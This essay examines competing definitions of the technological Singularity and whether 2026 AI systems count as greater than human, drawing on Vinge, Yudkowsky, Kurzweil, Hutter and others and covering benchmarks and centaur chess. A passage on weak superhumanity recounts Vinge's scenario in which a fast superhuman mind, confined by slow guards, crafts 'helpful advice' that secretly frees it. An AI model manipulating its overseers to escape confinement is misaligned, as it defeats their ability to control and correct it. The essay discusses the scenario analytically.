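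This differs from Vinge's definition in two ways. First, Yudkowsky wrote that the seed could be "far less than human", so the defining process could begin before any greater-than-human mind existed. Second, a mind far greater than any human's would not be enough if it could not improve itself or its successors. Still, in a post on *Human AI to superhuman*, Yudkowsky (1998) called his conception an instance of Vinge's. It included unknowability, greater-than-human intelligence and changes in the basic rules, and he added positive feedback.

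By 2000 he had returned to the single cause that Vinge named. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, written for people who wanted to bring the Singularity about, Yudkowsky (2000) wrote that it "is simply the creation of greater-than-human intelligence". Someone else had earlier defined a Singularitarian as a person who advocates the idea that technological progress will cause a singularity in human history. Yudkowsky redefined the word to mean a person who thinks it desirable to create greater-than-human intelligence by technology and works to that end. Singularitarians could now disagree about whether the Singularity involved positive feedback, among other questions.

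He also admitted that others defined the event differently. A person could be a Singularitarian, he wrote, while taking "Singularity" to mean a drastic global change brought about by accelerated technological progress rather than by the existence of greater-than-human intelligence. In both of these definitions the Singularity is the global change, whereas in the other passage it is the creation of the mind. His two wordings agree as long as greater minds always transform the world. If such a mind were created and the world did not change, a Singularity would have occurred under the other passage's wording but not under this one.

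One of Yudkowsky's principles, Globalism, draws a related distinction between the Singularity and the people who support it. He imagined a woman who expects the first uploaded person to win everything and leave humanity behind, and who wants to be that person. The event she is trying to bring about would qualify as a Singularity, but he would not call her a Singularitarian. He compared the word with "libertarian", which does not describe someone who wants liberty only for herself. A Singularitarian likewise has to want the Singularity to happen to the whole human race.

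### Why a brilliant idea did not count

Yudkowsky stated more explicitly than Vinge that a mind counted as greater than human only if it came from "a hardware improvement", and that a new philosophy of life was not enough. His reason was his principle of Ultratechnology, which holds that the Singularity is a natural event that people cause by technological means. He wrote that doing something by pressing a button is technology, while doing it by chanting a spell is magic. AI, altered neurons and direct connections between brains and computers all involve pressing buttons, but having a brilliant idea does not.

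The condition served more to protect the movement's vocabulary than to state a discovery about minds. Yudkowsky pointed out that thousands of stories, prophecies and rituals involve something one could call greater-than-human intelligence. He thought that if "Singularity" covered those, the idea would disintegrate and people with mystical aims might take it over. He allowed that a philosophy imported from a superhuman civilisation might quadruple people's IQs, but he did not expect that to happen here.

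The word "hardware" is a problem if taken literally, because the fast runaway he described in 1998 takes place in software. In September of that year, Yudkowsky told the list that existing computers would be enough for a Singularity, without progress in any field but his own. The condition makes better sense as a requirement that the physical thing doing the thinking be new, whether a computer or an altered brain, so a person with the same brain and better ideas would not qualify.

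Even on that reading, the condition excludes much more than mysticism. It also excludes writing, algebra and the experimental method, which all greatly increased what people with ordinary brains could work out. Without such a rule, someone could date the Singularity to the invention of writing, or agree with Damien Sullivan, a member of the list, that money, law and large firms had already brought it about. But a rule adopted to keep out cults is a poor reason to conclude that culture cannot produce superhuman intelligence. Someone who believes that human ability comes mainly from shared knowledge could fairly complain that Yudkowsky's condition assumes the answer to that question.

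### Kurzweil's accelerating change

The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the definition that reached the widest public. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) defined the Singularity as technological change so fast and deep that it amounts to "a rupture in the fabric of human history". He predicted that machine intelligence would surpass human intelligence within a few decades, leading to the Singularity. Greater-than-human intelligence is therefore part of the cause, but the Singularity itself is the fast, deep change. This definition is closer to the one in Ulam's recollection than to Vinge's because it describes a break in human history.

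Kurzweil expected the twenty-first century to bring 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. He also thought that the rate of exponential growth was itself growing exponentially. A curve like this, such as e^(e^t), soon far outgrows an ordinary exponential, but it still has a finite value at every date. No point on the curve marks a rupture by itself, so someone has to decide how rapid a change must be to count as one. The natural standard is how much change people and their institutions can absorb.

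### The three schools of 2007

By 2007 Yudkowsky was annoyed that writers kept mixing these ideas into what he called "Singularity paste". He sorted the ideas into three schools of thought and gave each a modest core claim and a strong one.

| School and advocates | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change (Kurzweil, John Smart) | Technology feeds on itself and so speeds up, while people expect change to continue at the pace they are used to | Progress follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date new inventions fairly precisely |
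| Event Horizon (Vinge) | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then differ in kind from the past | Nobody can predict what a mind will do without being at least as intelligent |
| Intelligence Explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | More intelligent minds can use their intelligence to become more intelligent still | Each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size |

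The strong claim about an intelligence explosion uses the same arithmetic as a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement led on average to 0.9 others, the first would start a chain of only about ten in all, since 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If the average were above one, the improvements would multiply until they reached a physical limit.

Yudkowsky's main point was that the three views' core claims support one another but their strong claims conflict. For example, a forecaster might extend Moore's Law to 2099, well past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. On the strong Event Horizon view, the forecaster cannot know what such minds will do. On the strong Intelligence Explosion view, they will improve hardware much faster than Moore's Law predicts. A person can therefore hold a moderate form of all three views, but cannot consistently claim that the future after smarter-than-human AI is unknowable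 and also predict the year of an invention in it.

Yudkowsky did not list the narrow definition, the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, as a separate school. He wanted a school of thought to have premises and conclusions, and by that standard the creation of a greater mind is a premise. Two of his schools, the Event Horizon and the Intelligence Explosion, both start from technology that improves on human intelligence but draw different conclusions from it.

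He nevertheless named the Event Horizon as the original meaning of the word, which only partly matches Vinge's usage. In 1998 Vinge had described the prediction horizon as only "part of what I wanted to convey". A reader of the *FAI FAQ draft*, which adopted the three schools, pointed out that Vinge's 1993 paper never mentions an event horizon. Vinge had mentioned the black hole in his Omni piece ten years earlier. Another reader observed that the physics was wrong, because physicists can predict what happens to something that crosses an event horizon. Their theory fails only at or near the singularity inside.

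### Growth models and the retreat from the word

Some researchers were meanwhile turning the looser ideas into equations. Sandberg (2010), in *An Overview of Models of Technological Singularity*, reviewed conceptual sketches, economic growth models and attempts to fit curves to historical data. He concluded that even small increasing returns generally produce radical growth. Suppose that output x grows according to

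dx/dt = kx^(1+a)

With a = 0 this is ordinary exponential growth. With any positive a, x reaches infinity at the finite time T = 1/(akx₀^a), where x₀ is the starting value. If x₀ = 1 and k is 3 per cent a year, T is about 33 years for a = 1 and about 333 years for a = 0.1. Sandberg also thought growth would probably be extremely rapid if "mental capital" could be copied, as it could with AI or brain emulation. Growth could then explode without greater-than-human intelligence, as in Hanson's economy of emulated brains.

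Later, on his website, Yudkowsky advised readers to "forget the word". He wrote that "Singularity" had a much narrower meaning when he and others founded the institute now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and that it had since acquired "all sorts of unsavory connotations". The kind he worked on had little to do with Moore's Law. He still emphasized the cause Vinge had given, that technology would soon break the upper limit on intelligence that had held since humans appeared.

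Other writers did much the same. Muehlhauser (2012) began a paper on the intelligence explosion by listing what he was not claiming, including that Moore's Law would continue and that AI progress would accelerate. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom set aside the "miscellaneous notions" that people group under the term "singularity".

### Why they could not agree

On 18 September 1998, Yudkowsky offered a psychological explanation for the disagreement in a parody of the King James Bible, where each person sees the Singularity through his own profession. In the parody, Vinge, a mathematician, sees models breaking down. The nanotechnologist Eric Drexler sees complete control over matter, and Hanson, an economist, sees a rapid but knowable revolution like earlier ones. Yudkowsky, who loves intelligence, sees intelligence tearing down the foundations of the world. Each trusts his own field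 above the others, and at the end "they are still debating".

This is partly right, but Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what kind of thing they were discussing. Hanson wanted to examine one concept, Vinge's. Yudkowsky replied that the Singularity was "a real event that happens to a civilization". In his view, Vinge had noticed it, not invented it, and everyone's conceptions were irrelevant except where they described the event accurately.

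People treat natural things this way. Chemists could study water before they knew its composition, and correct earlier mistakes about it, because they had samples to examine. No Singularity has occurred, so only a description can determine which future event the word refers to, and people with different descriptions may be talking about different events. Yudkowsky was right that definitions do not change what will happen, but he still needed one to know what he was predicting.

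Earlier in the same thread, Yudkowsky (1998) had argued that Vinge's idea was too abstract to test. He proposed debating a concrete path to the Singularity instead, and listed six matters that would decide whether it happened. Five were computers, self-improving AI, the technology and the science of enhancing minds, and what enhanced minds could build. The sixth was the course of human society, which people could include if they thought it would disrupt the technological trends. In this approach, society could disrupt the Singularity but is not part of what defines it.

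Hanson thought the narrow definition left out the interesting part, which was timing. He thought most thoughtful people would agree that minds far beyond ours might exist in a billion years. Vinge, however, expected such minds within decades, and he expected them to transform the world within a few years after that. If Hanson was right, a definition that leaves out timing is easy to agree with because it omits what people disagree about.

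### The case for a narrow definition

The strongest argument for the narrow definition is that it leaves those disagreements open. Vinge named one "precise cause", the creation of minds with greater than human intelligence. If a laboratory announced such a mind, someone who also builds rapid change into the word "Singularity" could easily reason that the Singularity had begun, and therefore that explosive progress had begun too. On the narrow definition, the second conclusion needs separate evidence. The definition also implies neither a good nor a bad outcome, so the wiser society Brin described and the destruction of humanity Vinge described both remain possible.

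It also makes the claim easier to test. Once observers agree which fields matter, they can compare a system with the best human in each. That is difficult, but a "rupture in the fabric of human history" is harder to recognise, and an inflexion point can be identified only afterwards.

Bostrom said that the choice among his three claims was a matter of words, and one could say the same of this whole dispute. Two imaginary worlds show what difference the choice makes.

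In the slow world, a company builds a system that surpasses every human scientist in every field, but it is extremely expensive to run and the law allows only a few uses. Fifty years later, the economy and daily life have changed no faster than before. In the fast world, firms copy the minds of ordinary workers into computers that run them at ordinary human speed. The economy doubles every year and is about a thousand times larger after ten years, but no copy is more intelligent than its original, and nobody organises the copies into anything that could be called a greater mind.

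| Definition | Essential feature | Singularity in the slow world? | Singularity in the fast world? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | Technology creates greater-than-human intelligence | Yes | No |
| Broderick's Spike, 1997 | Progress outruns confident forecasting | Probably not | Yes |
| Sandberg's transcension, by 1998 | People become more than human | No | Doubtful, since the copies stay ordinary |
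| Inflexion point, by 1998 | Progress reaches its fastest rate | No | Only when growth begins to slow |
| Chislenko's Concept Horizon, 1998 | An observer can no longer follow events | Depends on the observer | Depends on the observer |
| Yudkowsky, 1998 | Positive feedback runs away | No | Only if economic feedback counts |
| Yudkowsky, 2000 | Technology creates greater-than-human intelligence, with new hardware | Yes | No |
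| Kurzweil, 2001 | Change becomes rapid enough to rupture history | No | Yes |

Each world is a problem for one of the definitions. In the slow world, anyone who defines the Singularity by speed has to say that nothing singular happened when humans stopped being the most intelligent beings on Earth. Max More, who expected a gradual "Surge" rather than a Singularity, might be comfortable saying so. The fast world is a harder problem for Vinge. People there would live through a greater upheaval than the Industrial Revolution, and human affairs as we know them could hardly continue, yet by his definition the Singularity would still lie ahead. His defenders can call the upheaval a growth explosion, but they would be giving the duller name to what most people in that world would regard as the more important event.

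Those who call the dispute verbal are right that no fact about either world depends on the label, but the label does affect how to read a forecast. Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if the Singularity came after 2030, and Kurzweil later gave its date as 2045. Both could be right under different definitions, if a greater-than-human mind appeared by 2030 but history did not rupture until 2045.

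## What counts as greater-than-human intelligence, and has AI reached it?

Vinge's definition names greater-than-human intelligence as the cause of the Singularity but gives no test for it. A mind might surpass people by thinking faster or by thinking better, and it might do so in every field or only in a few. The AI systems of 2026 are greater than human by some of these standards but not by others.

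### A faster mind and a better one

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, introduced weak and strong superhumanity in an argument about confinement. Drexler, the nanotechnologist, had suggested that people could confine superhuman machines with physical barriers or strict rules and safely use their results. Vinge asked his readers to imagine that masters who thought a million times more slowly had locked them in a house with limited data access to the outside. He had little doubt that the prisoner, over some years of their own time, could think of "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free.

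A mind that runs a million times faster than a human one would experience about 11.6 days in every second of outside time. It could spend two years planning an escape while its guards spent about a minute reading its latest message. In a week of outside time it would live for about 19,000 years, which may be why Vinge expected it to "burn out in a few weeks".

This is weak superhumanity. Vinge's dog, running at the same speed, would live through its thousand years in under nine hours, probably without a single human insight. But he thought something different might happen if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up. Strong superhumanity is what a comparable rewiring might do for a human mind, though Vinge admitted that it was hard to say precisely what strong superhumanity would be like.

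A mind could also be better without being faster. Vinge mentioned the far-fetched possibility of running a human-equivalent mind on weak hardware, which would make it "literally slow". A strongly superhuman mind could also be slow, taking a century to produce a theory that no human physicist could ever have found.

Vinge counted weak superhumanity as a form of superintelligence, but whether a mind of this kind seems superhuman depends on the observer. In the posts that Finney and colleagues exchanged in September 1998, he considered uploaded minds running at ever higher speeds. If speed were all they gained, he wrote, they "would not become much greater within themselves", but the outside world would see a kind of superhumanity. An ordinary chemist running a million times faster could do a year's thinking in about half a minute. This would astonish her clients, though she would know that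 she was having the same ideas as before.

In the Alignment Forum's entry on superintelligence, TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Sotala use "weak" and "strong" differently from Vinge. They call a superintelligence weak if it develops from humans and strong if its architecture differs from that of the human brain. An uploaded human mind with greatly improved thinking would be weak by their definition but strong by Vinge's.

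### How much better, and at what?

The same entry quotes Bostrom's 1997 definition of a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Bostrom counted social skills and wisdom among these fields, as well as creative work in science. This standard is demanding because the mind must beat the best humans, not just average ones, by a wide margin in almost every field. Good's ultraintelligent machine had to be just as broad, since it surpassed "all the intellectual activities" of any human. Vinge's phrase "greater than human intelligence" specifies neither the margin nor the range of fields.

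Another approach takes account of what a mind uses as well as what it achieves. Yudkowsky later proposed that intelligence is optimisation power relative to resources. Optimisation power measures how well an agent can steer events towards outcomes that it prefers. If only a fraction p of the possible outcomes are at least as good as the one it brings about, its optimisation power is

−log₂ p bits

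Suppose a safe has 1,024 possible combinations and only one opens it. Opening it takes 10 bits of optimisation, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A burglar who tries combinations one by one and a burglar who works out the right one from the owner's diary both achieve 10 bits. The burglar with the diary needs far fewer attempts, and so shows more intelligence.

Yudkowsky's earlier *Singularity Analysis* (1998) held that an AI's raw computing power and how efficiently it used that power together determined its intelligence, so giving it more hardware would make it more intelligent. Under his later definition, more hardware may not increase intelligence, because the resources grow along with the results. For example, a weakly superhuman mind that needed a million times the hardware to think a million times faster might have gained no intelligence.

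If intelligence is measured relative to the resources used, the human brain does very well, since it runs on about 20 watts. By that measure, an AI that filled a data centre could outdo every living scientist and still count as less intelligent than any of them. The measure may be sensible for comparing designs, but it is a poor test for the Singularity, because the AI's discoveries would change history in the same way however much electricity it used, as long as someone could pay for it.

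Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, relied on a definition that puts more weight on breadth. It describes intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In its mathematical form, an agent π has the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments μ. V is the agent's expected performance in an environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes that environment. Simpler environments therefore count for more, and an environment that takes ten extra bits to describe has about a thousandth of the weight. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, may have been the best chess player on Earth, but it would score very low because it could do nothing else.

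Nobody can calculate this score exactly, because no general procedure can find the shortest program for every environment. The definition is still useful because it implies that intelligence has an upper limit. The score always lies between zero and one, and a theoretical agent called AIXI, which no real computer could run, has the highest possible score.

Hutter used games to explain how intelligence could have a limit. In a world containing only noughts and crosses, a player who never lost would be as intelligent as possible, and a million times more speed would not make that player more intelligent. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but no feasible computer could search the game to its end, so players can keep improving without reaching perfect play. Changing the scale can make this progress look explosive. If I is a player's intelligence and perfect play is 1, then 1/(1 − I) rises from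 10 to 100 to 1,000 as I goes from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999. Hutter did not think this mathematical singularity would be a real intelligence explosion.

If people were already close to the limit of intelligence, a machine could be somewhat more intelligent than they are but not incomprehensibly so. Hutter doubted that people were that close and saw no good argument for it, but he could not rule it out. He also pointed out that a tiny advantage might matter a great deal among near-perfect competitors, as a split second can decide a race.

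### An explosion seen from inside and outside

Hutter also separated two processes that people often discuss as one. A speed explosion is a rapid increase in computing resources, while an intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in intelligence far beyond the human level. To show how they differ, he imagined software minds (the insiders) living in a virtual world while ordinary humans (the outsiders) watched from the real one.

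Suppose that faster computers speed up everything in the virtual world equally. The insiders would not notice this speed explosion or feel any more intelligent, because their thoughts and surroundings would speed up together. If they had a window onto the real world, they would see it slow down, and the people in it would seem slower but no less clever.

If the insiders sped up but their surroundings did not, they would have more time to think about each observation but would wait longer, by their own clock, for the next one. Vinge's prisoner has 11.6 days to think about each second of events. Hutter expected the extra thought to improve decisions, but suspected there might be a limit to how much anyone can do with so little information.

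The outsiders would see factories producing better and better computers. For a while they could record what happened in the virtual world and play it back in slow motion, falling further behind as they did. Eventually they could measure only crude physical properties. The insiders would have good reasons to compress their information, such as saving memory, and perfectly compressed information looks exactly like random noise. Hutter doubted that the outsiders would still connect what they saw with intelligence. Vinge had similarly suggested in 1998 that people might fail to recognise a superhuman creation as an intelligence and take it for another force of nature.

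All this assumes that the computers improve without taking up more matter. If they spread outwards instead, the outsiders would have to compete with them for resources and would probably have no option but to flee.

Hutter concluded that an intelligence explosion might be unobservable, and asked whether one would have happened if neither insiders nor outsiders experienced it. This is a smaller problem for Vinge's definition than for Good's explosion, because Vinge's Singularity requires only that a greater-than-human mind exists. Hutter accepted that outsiders might see intelligence increase up to a point, so they could see a mind pass the human level even if they could not follow what it did later.

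### Could people understand a greater mind?

Vinge's dog suggests that a better mind would be closed to us, as ours is to a dog. Hanson had objected that humans differ from animals in having general language and reasoning. Damien Sullivan reached much the same conclusion from the theory of computation. He held that all sentient beings share one area of comprehensibility, so that whatever one of them can understand, the others can understand too, given enough time and information. His reasoning ran roughly as follows:

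1. A universal Turing machine is a simple, idealised computer that can carry out any computation that any other computer can.
2. A person can carry out the steps of such a machine by hand.
3. Those who expect superhuman AI assume that thinking is a kind of computation.
4. A person could therefore work through anything that an AI might think.

In July 1998, Sullivan wrote to the list, "If the computer can emulate me, I can emulate the computer." He found it slightly incoherent to argue from the theory of computation that machines can think and then expect them to become something beyond that theory. He imagined superintelligences as bigger and faster than people, but understandable.

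He added a condition: "Unless we run out of memory." He also accepted that a detailed understanding might come too late to be useful, just as an old processor might crack a code only after a newer code had replaced it. The delay could be very long, since a person who carried out one step a second would need almost 32 years to follow one second of work by a computer that performs a billion.

Yudkowsky called Sullivan's claim "flat wrong" and focused on memory. He described a process that no Turing machine with fewer than a quintillion (10¹⁸) states could reproduce. A person with endless paper and time could carry out every step, but the brain has only about 10¹⁴ synapses, so it could never represent the behaviour of the whole process, let alone understand it. The person would take part in the computation without understanding it, as the silicon atoms in a chip do. Yudkowsky thought that even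 if he simulated someone's neurons by hand, he would probably never glimpse that person's thoughts.

Yudkowsky was right that carrying out steps is not the same as understanding them, and this defeats the strongest version of Sullivan's argument. But his example shows only that some processes are too large for us. The atmosphere contains far more molecules than a brain has synapses, yet meteorologists understand a good deal about it by ignoring most of the detail. Yudkowsky excluded such shortcuts by choosing a process that nothing smaller could reproduce exactly, but understanding seldom requires an exact copy. He himself questioned whether a real Singularity would involve processes that large. He was more confident that a sufficiently intelligent mind could write short programs so dense that people could read the code and still not understand how it worked.

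A greater mind could still be comprehensible. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, six billion people know a trillion words between them, while an AI has heard only a hundred words but has worked out the concept of a letter. The AI has noticed something that all those people missed, so it is better at this in kind and not just faster. But they could easily understand what a letter is once the AI explained it. People can therefore accept most of what Sullivan and Hanson said about comprehension and still expect strong superhumanity, because it can take a better mind to find an idea than to understand it.

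### What AI could do by autumn 2026

By then, AI systems had reached expert level on tests that had recently seemed very hard. Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best AI solved about 5 per cent of its 50 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43, as the news outlet QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish between the best systems. The two sets of problems differ, but the corrections cannot explain most of the rise.

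ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out how to act in unfamiliar, game-like environments, all of which humans can solve. When it was released in March 2026, the best AI scored about 0.5 per cent. Six months later, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reported two scores for Astra on the same day, each using a different harness, the software that connects a model to a test. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Foundation's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that used features OpenAI had designed to manage the model's context, the information available to it as it works. The Foundation treats the lower figure as the fair comparison between companies' models.

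Which figure better measures Astra's intelligence depends on what counts as part of the mind. A system's tools for keeping track of a long task could reasonably count, since few people would test a mathematician without letting her write anything down. But if engineers adapt those tools to a particular kind of test, they deserve some of the credit for the result. The standard harness is a better measure of the model itself than the other harness, which better shows what the model and its supporting software can do together.

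Neither test could show that a mind is greater than human in Bostrom's sense. Because people can solve every environment in ARC-AGI-3, a perfect score would show only that an AI has caught up with them on those tasks. FrontierMath is better evidence, since probably very few mathematicians could solve so many problems from so many fields. But its problems have definite answers that their authors already know, so it doesn't test whether an AI can decide, as a researcher must, which questions are worth asking and whether an unexpected result means anything.

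Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested that kind of work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave AI agents research questions from unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the outcome was similar.

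The study covers only two cases, and authors may judge harshly when someone else answers their research question. Both models are also older than Astra, which might have done better. The study still matters because Good's argument depends on the ability to design better AI. An agent that handles the engineering is extremely useful, but if experts reject the research it produces, it does not yet surpass them at their own work.

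So whether AI has reached greater-than-human intelligence as of autumn 2026 depends on how many fields the definition covers. If being better than every human in one intellectual field is enough, AI qualified long ago, when chess programs became unbeatable. If it must surpass the best people in practically every field, as Bostrom required, these results do not show that any system has done so.

### Why there is no single crossing date

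AI surpasses humans at different abilities at different times, so people can disagree about when it exceeds human intelligence. Someone who requires only one superhuman ability will choose the date when AI first surpasses the best human at anything, while someone who requires every ability will wait until it has surpassed the best human at the last one. These dates may be many decades apart.

Averaging does not solve the problem, because the result depends on how much weight each ability gets. An AI might be far better than any human at mathematics, slightly better at programming, and worse at judging which research is worth doing. Two examiners could agree on all its test results and still disagree about whether it has passed the human level, if one gives most weight to mathematics and the other to judgement. Hutter's definition fixes the weights, but it cannot settle such a disagreement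 because nobody can compute the score.

AI may also never be at exactly the human level. Yudkowsky argued in 1998 that a machine with every human ability would already be well beyond human, because it would also have a computer's speed and accuracy. He imagined the chess champion Garry Kasparov joined to the computer Deep Blue. If Kasparov wondered how to get his queen to a particular square, Deep Blue would check a million moves for him in a fraction of a second. If Yudkowsky was right, an AI that matched people overall would probably have some abilities below theirs and others far above. By the time it had no weaknesses left, it would have been superhuman in most respects for years.

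Vinge saw that this could make the Singularity hard to date. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (2005), he said that people might disagree about when a soft takeoff began and ended. His definition still describes an event, but the event may have no exact date. Historians have the same difficulty dating the Industrial Revolution, though they agree that it happened.

### Who thinks that it has begun?

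Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, came close to saying so in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". This claim, that AI is helping to build better AI, fits Yudkowsky's 1998 definition of the Singularity as runaway positive feedback better than it fits Vinge's. Self-improvement could begin before any system was more intelligent than a human, while people still directed much of the work.

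The sceptics usually apply a different threshold, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly an AI with the general abilities of a person. In September 2026 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed that Astra is AGI, as Expansión (2026) reported in *AGI has arrived*. The ARC Prize Foundation also said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI, despite the score of 99.9 per cent. Anyone who doubts that a system has the full range of human abilities will also deny that it is a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. They could still agree with Amodei about self-improvement, because an AI can be good at improving AI without being good at everything.

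Vinge recalled that at the 1982 AI conference where he first used the term, someone in the audience thought that one version of the Singularity had happened centuries ago. That version treats humanity and its technology as a single great organism, so it doesn't require any individual mind, human or artificial, to be more intelligent than a person.

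## Does it matter whether the greater mind is an AI or an enhanced human?

A greater-than-human mind need not be an AI. Vinge listed four ways in which technology might create one:

1. Engineers build a computer that is "awake" and more intelligent than any person.
2. A large computer network "wakes up" together with its users.
3. The link between a computer and its user becomes so close that one can reasonably call the user superhumanly intelligent.
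4. Biologists find a way to improve the human intellect itself.

His definition is neutral between these routes because it specifies a result and not a method. Either a machine or a surgically altered physicist would bring about the Singularity by surpassing every unaltered human in intelligence.

Vinge also thought that several routes made the event more likely. If each of the four had an even chance of failing, independently of the others, all four would fail only one time in sixteen. But he noted that the first three depend on better computer hardware, so all three could fail together if hardware stopped improving.

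The third route makes it hard to tell whose intelligence a test measures. Even in 1993, Vinge thought that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. He evidently did not think this meant the Singularity had happened. Psychologists write those tests for people working unaided, so a perfect score would mainly show that the test was too easy for a person with a workstation. That combination would be unremarkable among other experts with workstations.

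### The easier road

Vinge thought it "very likely" that intelligence amplification, or IA, was a much easier way to reach superhumanity than building a separate AI. Evolution had already solved the hardest problems, he thought, so researchers enhancing a person could start from a brain that sees, speaks and plans. To build an AI, they would have to work out what people really are and then build all of that into a machine.

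IA also doesn't need a large project. Vinge argued that every improvement in people's access to information, or in their ability to pass it on, increases natural intelligence "in some sense", although most developers don't see their work that way. He found a conjectural precedent in biology for how new minds might grow out of old ones. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith had speculated that life as we know it began as an adjunct to a more primitive kind of life based on growing crystals, and the biologist Lynn Margulis had argued that partnership between organisms is a major force in evolution.

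Damien Sullivan described a working example in the posts that Finney and colleagues exchanged in 1998. An engineer uses one chip to lay out and simulate a faster one, uses that to design the next, and so on. Sullivan doubted that anyone could design current chips within two years without using earlier ones, and thought it might not be possible at all. The computer checks complicated possibilities quickly and accurately, which leaves the engineer free to think of new ones. Sullivan expected this loop to produce exponential growth but saw no reason for it to become explosive.

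Vinge's argument that intelligence amplification (IA) would be easier than AI rests on a weak premise, that engineers would have to work out what people are before they could build AI. The engineers behind today's AI skipped much of that step by training neural networks on examples. IA does start from a finished brain, but that is an advantage only if engineers can add to it, and brains did not evolve to be upgraded.

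By September 1998 Vinge no longer put IA first. He ranked it third among his scenarios, behind a very hard takeoff and no Singularity, and tied with "Metaman". This idea, from a book by Gregory Stock, is that humanity and its machines form one great organism. Vinge agreed that IA might develop slowly, but thought it might be explosive once it happened, and that it could "sneak up on us" out of research that seemed irrelevant to the public. He saw a "high possibility of a hard takeoff" for AI.

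This ranking does not contradict what Vinge wrote in 1993, because an easier route can still take longer, and because he was ranking whole scenarios, some of which could involve several routes. He still listed IA among the possible routes in his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, as a possible "radical endpoint" of research on human-computer interfaces.

### Copying, speeding up and rewriting

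The argument that AI will come first is that people can copy, speed up and experiment on software in ways they can't with brains. A laboratory with a program as good as its best chip designer could run a thousand copies the next day if it had enough computers, whereas each new human designer takes more than twenty years to raise and educate. Faster hardware would make every copy think faster. Engineers could also alter one copy, test it and delete it if it was worse, but a surgeon who altered a person's brain could not restore the earlier version.

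John Clark, a member of the Extropians list, made a similar point about inheritance. Culture evolves quickly because people can pass on what they have learned, much as Jean-Baptiste Lamarck wrongly thought animals pass on traits they acquire during life. But a person's children still start with brains that have learned nothing. Clark argued that the distinction between physical and cultural evolution would vanish for an AI, because it could pass everything it acquired straight to its successor. Hanson accepted that this would make AI change faster if all else were equal, but asked how much faster, and whether all else was equal.

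His question is fair, because copies need computers, and computers cost money. Rewriting a neural network is also harder than it sounds, because nobody wrote its rules. Its makers can rarely find the part that needs correcting, and often have to train the network again and see whether it has improved. But they can repeat the attempt many times on the same network, which nobody can do with a brain.

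Brain emulation, or uploading, falls between AI and human enhancement. An emulation would be software, so its owners could copy it and run it faster, but it would begin with a particular human's memories and character. Vinge saw a "special virtue" in the idea, which Bostrom had raised in 1998, because it avoids most people's arguments that machine intelligence is impossible. The builders would only have to copy a mind accurately, without understanding how it produces intelligence. Without that understanding, though, they might have no idea how to improve it. Vinge noted that in its most conservative form uploading gives only weak superhumanity, a human-like mind that runs faster, and that even an immortal upload would stay within "the compass of the original blueprint".

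In 1998, Yudkowsky defined the Singularity by a positive feedback that he expected to arise from uploaded humans or people with altered brains as well as from AIs. If he was right, the advantages of software affect how soon the feedback becomes strong, but not whether it can happen.

### What happened to the chess teams

One of Vinge's proposals for IA was modest enough for people to try. He suggested that some chess tournaments admit teams of humans and computers. Chess programs could already beat almost all humans, and he asked how much work anyone had done on using that power to make a human player "even better".

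In 1998 the world champion Garry Kasparov introduced advanced chess, in which a single player used engines (chess-playing programs) to extend their own analysis, according to *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026), a review of chess research. It seemed sensible for the engine to calculate tactics while the human supplied judgement and long-term plans. In "freestyle" chess, which followed, teams could combine several people and engines. Kasparov concluded from these events that skill in directing the engines could make up for being weaker at chess.

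For a while, combining humans and machines seems to have worked in chess. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) recounts that human-machine teams, known as centaurs, outperformed the best humans and the best machines playing alone in freestyle tournaments held between 2005 and 2008. The players reported that they could tell where they had an advantage over their program, even though it was superhuman overall.

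The quality of the moves gives a less clear answer. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used Stockfish 4, released in 2013, to judge 850 freestyle performances and a nearly equal number by computers alone from the same years. Freestyle teams had 42 of the best 50 performances when judged by how often they chose Stockfish's preferred move, but they did slightly worse than the computers when judged by the average size of their errors. Many of the most accurate computer games came from matches with more thinking time than the freestyle events allowed, so the comparison may be a little unfair to the teams. Still, it suggests that their advantage was small even at its height.

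*"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, recalled that the human had usually decided which program to trust when programs disagreed, rather than adding chess judgement. Engines then became so strong that this no longer made sense. Later, strong engines with quite different principles appeared, so the choice between them mattered again, but by then a program was making it.

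Correspondence chess, where players have days to think and may use engines freely, shows how little humans could still add to the engines. Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with twelve more wins than losses. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) described winning the 32nd with only two more wins than losses, and one of his wins came from a clerical error. By 2023, strong events regularly ended without any wins.

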